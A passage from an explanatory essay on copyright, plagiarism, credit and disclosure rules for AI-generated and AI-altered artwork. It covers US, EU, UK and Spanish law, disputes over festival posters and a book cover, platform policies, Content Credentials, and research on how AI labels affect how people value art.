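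The Düsseldorf ruling offers the rival only limited help with version 2. The photographer in that case did not design the dog, whereas the designer drew every line of her heron and the oil-paint effect kept those lines. The rival also has no general fair use defence in Europe, because EU law has a closed list of exceptions. The exception for parody and pastiche would suit the mocking magazine better than a seller of prints. In Britain he might have a claim to the painted surface under section 9(3), since English courts have accepted that an infringing adaptation can have its own copyright, which the US Act usually rules out. He still could not sell the picture without the designer's permission.

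For version 3, the rival's short request resembles the two lines for the law-book logo and the prompt for the butterfly chair. Even under Li v. Liu, the image would be unlikely to qualify for copyright, because he changed no settings and refined nothing. If the model had memorised the poster, the outcome would depend on the country. The Munich court would look first to the company that runs the model, though the rival would still be liable for the prints he sold. In Japan, the designer would have an advantage that US law has not given her. The Agency for Cultural Affairs normally treats a work's presence in the training data as enough to show that a similar output relied on it, even if the user had never seen the work.

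The designer's own version 4 is safest in Germany, where the Frankfurt court let the songwriter keep her rights after AI had altered her text. Similarly, TCI Law argues in *Requirements for Copyright Protection for AI-generated Content* that an AI reworking of a user's own photograph should qualify for copyright. This is persuasive as long as the designer's drawing remains recognisable. Only Britain's section 9(3) offers her a claim to the snow without requiring creative choices, which she did not make.

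## Plagiarism, credit and disclosure among designers

Plagiarism means presenting another person's work as one's own. Copyright law determines who owns a picture and who may sell it, but someone with the right to sell a picture can still lie about who made it. US copyright law has no offence called plagiarism, so designers mostly deal with it through professional codes, contracts and the rules of competitions and marketplaces.

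### Plagiarism without infringement, and infringement with credit

Suppose a designer finds a heron poster from 1895, has an AI tool sharpen it and exhibits it as his own drawing. He infringes no copyright, because the poster is in the public domain. He still plagiarises its maker, because visitors admire him for lines that somebody else drew. A caption reading "after a poster of 1895" would correct this.

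Copying a style is harder to judge. A rival might use an AI tool to generate a kingfisher in a designer's style of flat slate blue and ochre. If he tells a client that he spent years developing the look, he takes credit for her work, even though copyright leaves her style free for anyone to use. If he sells the image without making any claim about the look, most designers would probably call it unoriginal but not plagiarism, since artists often pick up styles from one another and few people expect a credit line for it.

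Infringement can also happen with full credit. If the rival sells version 1 with the designer's name and the words "recoloured with AI" under it, he deceives nobody but still needs her permission. Credit can even make matters worse. In his post *AI is blatantly riping off artists* (Whamond, 2026), the cartoonist Dave Whamond complains most about people who replace his punchlines, usually with something offensive, and leave his name on the cartoon, so that readers think he wrote the new joke.

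### Whether an AI user may say "I made this"

Buyers often pay for a picture partly because of who made it. According to the OECD's *Influencer Sells AI-Generated Art as Original, Faces Backlash and Admits Deception* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the Brazilian influencer Karen Bachini sold illustrations by subscription as original artwork. She later admitted she had used AI tools to create or finish them, and apologised. Her subscribers had a fair complaint even if the pictures copied no particular artist, because they had paid for her drawing.

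Artists are more divided over AI when its use is disclosed. In *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*, May (2026) reports that a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art split creative workers evenly.

People who say they made an AI picture often point to their effort and taste. Hyperallergic's *AI Art With Human “Expressive Elements” Can Be Copyrighted* reports Jason Allen's argument that his 624 prompts took more than "bare minimal mental effort". He must also have rejected some 2,500 pictures to arrive at one. This work better supports a claim that he chose the picture than a claim that he made it. An art director who turns down 600 sketches has also worked hard and shown taste, but the credit line still names the illustrator. A photographer who picks one frame out of hundreds does get credit for her eye, but she also took the frames she rejected.

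Control is a stronger ground for claiming credit. A user who places the heron, reeds and sun with 40 separate instructions has composed a picture, whether or not a court would recognize his copyright. But he did not paint the feathers, and a client who hires him because of them will be disappointed when she asks him to paint a mural. His defenders can compare him to a potter, who shapes a pot but does not control how the glaze runs in the kiln. That comparison supports his claim to the composition but not to the feathers.

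Other critics object on behalf of the artists in the training data. The illustrator of the *Blacksad* comics calls AI plagiarism and a catastrophe for his trade (Cenizo, 2026, *Juanjo Guarnido, dibujante de 'Blacksad', el cómic superventas español*). On this view, no user can honestly say "I made this" about a picture that depends on the unpaid work of millions of people. The best reply is that human artists also learn from thousands of pictures they never credit, and that nobody can trace most outputs to particular sources. This is a good answer about credit but does not address consent, because seeing her name on a list of millions would not satisfy an artist who never agreed to the training. The reply also fails when the user typed an artist's name into the prompt or uploaded her picture, because he then knows whose work he used and can say so.

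The best comparison for people who write prompts is with artists who use assistants. Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and in 1967 he wrote of conceptual art that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art". Museums credit the drawings to him, but visitors know how he worked, and labels often name the people who first drew a piece. In commercial illustration, by contrast, people assume that whoever signs a picture drew it, so a prompter who signs one without saying how it was made misleads them.

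Collage is a weaker precedent for using AI image tools. A collagist also builds pictures from other people's images, but she chooses each piece, and viewers can usually see that she cut it from something else. Someone using an image model doesn't know what the model drew on or how much.

Most of these disagreements shrink when the credit line describes what each person did. For version 2, an honest line might read "AI-generated oil painting, made by the rival from a poster by the designer". Professional designers already divide credit roughly this way. Under the standards of professional practice set by AIGA, the largest American design association, a designer may not claim sole credit for a design on which other designers collaborated, and must identify her own part. AIGA wrote these standards for teams of people, but they work just as well for a person using an AI tool.

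### Credit in American law

The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA) gives some artists the right to claim authorship of their work, to keep their names off work they did not make, and to object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. It covers paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures that exist in a single copy or in a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200, and some exhibition photographs. It excludes posters, applied art, advertising, electronic publications and works made for hire. In Pollara v. Seymour (2003), the Second Circuit denied protection even to a large hand-painted banner because the artist had made it to promote a cause.

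The designer's original drawing might qualify as a single copy under VARA, so she might be able to sue someone who bought the sheet and painted over it. She has no VARA claim over versions 1 and 2, because the rival altered a reproduction.

Trademark law used to look more promising, since the Lanham Act forbids false statements about the origin of goods. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), the Supreme Court ruled out most uses of the Act to claim credit for authorship. Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar bought tapes of the series, edited them and sold the result as its own production without mentioning the source. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Otherwise, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, the Lanham Act would create "a species of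 mutant copyright law". Under this ruling, a rival who prints the heron poster and sells it under his own name does not misstate its origin, because he produced the physical copies.

Dastar concerned missing credit. An artist whose name appears on goods she did not make is in a stronger legal position, because buyers may think she produced or approved them. May's *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has put real cartoonists' names on fake *New Yorker* cartoons. One cartoon of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry carried the signature "BLOPER", which belongs to the cartoonist Brendan Loper. Qué!'s *ChatGPT firma dibujantes de The New Yorker* (2026) reports that a fake went viral and that Loper complained that ChatGPT had copied both his style and his signature. He cannot own the style, but the signature falsely attributes the cartoon to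 him. A trademark claim would still require commercial use, which someone who merely posts a joke may not have made.

### When the signature disappears

Section 1202 of the Copyright Act deals with names more directly by protecting "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, its author's name, the copyright owner's name and the terms of use. govinfo's *Integrity of copyright management information* gives the official text. Part (a) forbids people to provide false information "knowingly and with the intent to induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal infringement". Part (b) forbids them to remove or alter the information intentionally, or to distribute copies knowing that someone has removed it. In both cases under part (b), they must also know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help or hide an infringement.

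These mental requirements rule out many AI cases. A ChatGPT user who didn't notice Loper's signature in the corner did not intend to conceal anything. If a rival asks for an oil painting and the tool leaves out the designer's signature, it is hard to call that intentional removal. But if he paints a mask over the signature and tells the tool to fill the area with reeds, he plainly intends to remove it.

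Whamond's case is somewhere in between. He says somebody took his 2021 comic, changed it slightly, added a new copyright line and altered his name to "Whamend". Image models often garble lettering, so the misspelt name could be an accident, but a copyright line naming someone else as the owner is much harder to explain that way.

The claim is attractive to freelancers because statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and most courts do not require the artist to have registered the work first. A designer who registered too late for ordinary statutory damages could therefore still recover a useful sum if the rival removed her name.

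Whether the law covers altered copies is in dispute. In a suit by anonymous programmers over GitHub's coding assistant, a California judge held that part (b) applies only to identical copies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 11 February 2026, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* listed no opinion as of May.

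In a brief supporting GitHub, the technology trade group CCIA (2025) argued that part (b) concerns the removal of information from a copy, and that dropping the requirement would turn an anti-piracy rule into a "dangerous super-copyright". This argument has some merit, because without the requirement, anyone who made a similar picture without the original artist's name might face a claim for removing it. The App Association (2025), which represents software developers, had argued three months earlier that the requirement goes against Congress's intention that the law adapt as technology changes. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, adds that the section was originally meant to modernise copyright for the internet by keeping users informed of a work's terms.

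If the Ninth Circuit keeps the requirement, a change of colour might be enough to defeat a claim over version 1. The designer could still have a claim if the rival erased her signature from the saved file before recolouring it, because he would then have removed her name from an exact copy. The tool's history would show the order of the steps. If the tool does both in one pass, an exact copy without the signature may never exist.

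### Moral rights in Europe

The Berne Convention requires its members to let authors claim authorship and object to distortions that would harm their honour or reputation. Most European countries apply these moral rights to posters and commercial illustration as well as paintings. In France, the rights never expire and authors cannot sell them. German law also lets authors demand recognition and prohibit distortions of their work.

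British law gives designers a weaker right to credit. They must assert it before they can enforce it, and many contracts require them to waive it. But Britain also has a separate right against false attribution, which the politician Alan Clark used successfully in 1998 against a newspaper that had published spoof versions of his diaries. A cartoonist whose signature appears on someone else's joke could make a similar claim.

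Moral rights protect an author's expression, so they don't entitle anyone to credit for a style or a motif. The photographer who lost her case in Düsseldorf over the diving dog could hardly have demanded credit on a picture that copied none of her creative choices.

### The Alcalá festival poster

In August 2026 an illustrator accused the Spanish city of Alcalá de Henares of putting his drawings through an AI tool to make the poster for its annual festival. Qué!'s *Cartel de las fiestas de Alcalá con IA* (2026) identifies him as Juan Pedro Pintado and says the drawings show the *peñas*, the local clubs that take part in the festival. Pintado, who works as Pinty, says several of his characters and details appear in the campaign without his permission, according to El Plural's *Un artista denuncia al Ayuntamiento de Alcalá por utilizar sus dibujos* (2026).

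*Un artista acusa a Alcalá de Henares* (Martínez, 2026) reports the city's answer that a staff illustrator in its own design office made the campaign and used AI for part of it. Qué! describes this as a partial admission. The city admitted using AI, but that does not by itself concede that the drawings on the poster are Pintado's. Attributing the campaign to a staff illustrator does not help the city much either, because an illustrator's work can infringe copyright as easily as AI output can.

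The first question is what the staff illustrator gave the tool. If the design office kept its files, they should show whether he uploaded Pintado's drawings. Someone would then have to compare the characters one by one. Anyone in Alcalá may draw festival clubs in their usual dress, but a particular figure's face, pose and props could be Pintado's creative choices. A Spanish judge would ask whether those choices are recognisable in the poster, which is the test the EU Court of Justice set out in the furniture cases.

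The city might argue that it had a licence, for example if Pintado had supplied the drawings for an earlier event. Under Spanish law, such a licence covers only the uses that the contract states or necessarily implies. Permission to print a drawing in one year's programme would not obviously extend to using it in an AI tool to make another year's poster.

Article 14 of Spain's copyright law gives authors a right to be credited and a right to object to harmful alterations, and they cannot waive either. So even if the city had paid for the drawings, Pintado could ask for his name on a poster that visibly contains his characters. If the characters are his, crediting the whole poster to the staff illustrator would be plagiarism, though the staff illustrator would deserve credit for whatever he added. An American illustrator in Pintado's position would have a copyright claim but almost no right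 to be credited.

The dispute was Spain's second of the year over an AI-made festival or fair poster. OECD's *Artist Paco Roca's Poster Plagiarized by AI for Madrid Book Fair* (2026) records that San Martín de la Vega, a town near Madrid, advertised its book fair with an AI-generated poster that closely copied comics artist Paco Roca's poster for the Valencia book fair. The town's poster was taken down after Roca objected publicly, and the dispute led to legal action. Roca's case looks easier than Pintado's because both posters advertised a book fair and the whole poster was apparently copied.

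Artists also object to AI alterations by companies that may well have the right to make them. Netflix seems to have used AI to extend a poster for the animated series *Arcane*, leaving one character with a strange arm. 80 Level's *Riot Games Calls Netflix Using AI for Arcane Image Disrespectful to Artists* reports that the brand lead at Riot Games, whose game the series is based on, called this disrespectful to the people who worked on the show. The image then disappeared without anyone having to prove infringement.

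### Rules of competitions, stock libraries and marketplaces

Private rules on AI vary widely, and some are stricter than copyright law. The table lists the main rules of several large organisations as of 2025.

| Organisation | AI-generated pictures | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| World Press Photo, a photojournalism contest | Banned | Judges can ask for original files |
| Getty Images, a stock library | Banned from contributors | None needed, given the ban |
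| Adobe Stock, a stock library | Accepted | The contributor ticks a box and Adobe labels the picture |
| Etsy, a marketplace for crafts and design | Accepted if made from the seller's own prompts | The seller tells buyers in the listing |
| Amazon's self-publishing service | Accepted | The author tells Amazon, which does not tell buyers |

Adobe also bars contributors from submitting pictures made with other artists' names in the prompt. This rule protects style within Adobe's own marketplace, although copyright does not protect it. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated material but not AI-assisted material. It counts a picture produced by an AI tool as AI-generated even if the author edits it heavily. That is stricter than the Copyright Office's approach, under which substantial edits can earn a partial copyright.

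The disclosure rules at Adobe Stock, Etsy and Amazon require sellers to say that AI made a picture, but not whose picture it started from. A rival who used AI to rework a designer's picture could list the result on Etsy as AI-made and comply fully with the disclosure rule without naming the designer. Etsy separately forbids infringing goods, but it generally relies on copyright owners to report them.

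Sites also change their rules under pressure from users. ArtStation, where many game and film artists keep portfolios, faced mass protests over AI pictures in 2022. Foley (2026) reports in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that the site announced new action against AI pictures in September 2026, though some artists thought there was an easier solution.

Disclosure works only if the reader understands it. Allen entered his picture at the Colorado State Fair under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI tool, but they later said they would have given him the prize anyway.

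### Content Credentials and the EU labelling duties

Content Credentials attach such information to the file itself. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC maintains the standard, known as C2PA. Software that supports it writes a record of who made the file, with which tool and from which source pictures. It then computes a hash, a short number derived from the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a cryptographic key. A viewer's software can later recompute the hash, and if the two numbers differ, somebody has changed the picture since it was signed.

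With full support at every stage, version 2's credentials would list the heron poster as an ingredient, so anyone could trace the image back to the designer. The rival can prevent this by taking a screenshot, which carries none of the original record. Many websites also remove the record when users upload pictures. The signature proves only that the record has not changed, not that it is true, so the rival could sign the screenshot as his own work. Credentials are therefore more useful to an honest designer who wants to show how she worked than to one who wants to catch a plagiarist.

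Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for tools already on the market, so some older tools may have produced unmarked images into the autumn. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes in the course of their work to disclose them. A deepfake is AI content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a discreet notice is enough. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

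These duties do little for the designer. Nobody would mistake a poster of a heron for a real event, so the rival does not have to tell his customers anything about version 2. The duty to mark outputs has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. Swapping two colours arguably fits that exception, so version 1, which copies the most, may not carry a mark. Any mark that does appear shows only that AI produced the picture and does not name the designer.

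### What a label does to credit and value

Designers who disclose their use of AI may find that people value their work less. In six experiments with 2,965 people in total, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) varied whether a label attributed a picture to a human or to AI. Participants valued pictures less when these were labelled as AI-made, even when they could not distinguish them from human work, and even when they believed that a person had collaborated with the AI. They also judged human-made pictures more creative beside ones labelled as AI-made.

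To isolate the effect of labels, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled each one as made by a human or an AI. In two studies of about 150 people each, participants gave higher ratings to the pictures labelled as human-made. The gap was wider for profundity and monetary worth than for beauty.

These participants rated pictures on a screen, mostly without spending their own money, so the results do not predict what a poster would sell for. But the results show why a seller might not disclose using AI. The rival who labels version 2 honestly can expect buyers to think less of it, and the designer has a reason to advertise that she draws by hand.

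The way AI is described also affects how much credit the artist gets. After Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500, Epstein and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide responsibility for AI art. Participants who were told that the AI was an agent with its own creative role assigned less responsibility to the human artist than those who were told it was a tool. A user who wants credit therefore has a reason to call the software a tool, so his use of the word is weak evidence of how much he did.

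### False accusations

Because buyers value AI work less, an accusation of using AI can damage a designer who never touched it. *'People accused us of using AI for our Eurovision logo'* (Thake, 2026) reports that such accusations online spoiled the honour for the designer Amy Bedford, whose small Sheffield agency PALS made the logo for the 2026 Eurovision Song Contest. She had worked with more than 20 freelancers, according to Creative Boom's *Eurovision unveils new global identity for 70th anniversary*. *Did Eurovision 2026 Use AI?* (2026) reports that the freelancers, who included 3D artists and a hand-lettering specialist, spent eight months on the work. Bedford's best argument was a legal one, that a global brand which depends on trademarks could not have risked an AI logo.

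People often accuse designers of using AI only because a picture looks odd. John explains in *For proof AI accusations are getting out of hand, look no further* that viewers mistook the title lettering of the film *Hamnet* on Netflix for an AI error, when it reflected a historical detail they did not know. In late 2022, a moderator banned the illustrator Ben Moran from a large art forum on Reddit over a painting that looked AI-generated. When Moran offered to show the working files, the moderator replied that they would make no difference, because the design looked like AI no matter who had painted it.

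Detection software can make such mistakes look scientific. Willison (2024) quotes the artist Johanna Tarkela, who was upset that people had repeated a "detection site" verdict on her work as fact and asked them to look at an artist's portfolio first. Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many artists. Suppose a competition receives 1,000 entries, of which 100 are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the human ones. It flags 95 AI pictures and 45 human ones, so almost a third of the flagged entries are human-made.

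Some accusations of AI use turn out to be correct. In November 2026 readers raised concerns about the cover of the fantasy novel *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*. The book's authors, who write as Ilona Andrews, had a no-AI clause in their contract, and the publisher, Tor, had one in its contracts with artists. They asked Tor for proof that a human had made the art (Andrews, 2026, *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover*). Tor confirmed that the cover contained generative AI and withdrew it. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) adds that two artists had flagged the picture in Instagram comments, and that the authors now plan to request project files for all art they commission.

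The clauses did not prevent the problem, but they gave the authors grounds to ask for proof, and the publisher checked before anyone declared the artist guilty. Plagiarism Today argues that a person whose name is on a book's cover is responsible for its contents, whether an AI, a ghostwriter or an editor produced them, and the same reasoning applies to a signed poster.

A freelancer who keeps her sketches and layered files can show how she made a design if a client questions its origin. These files are also her best evidence in a copyright dispute. She does not have to give the client an editable copy, since she can show the layers on a video call.
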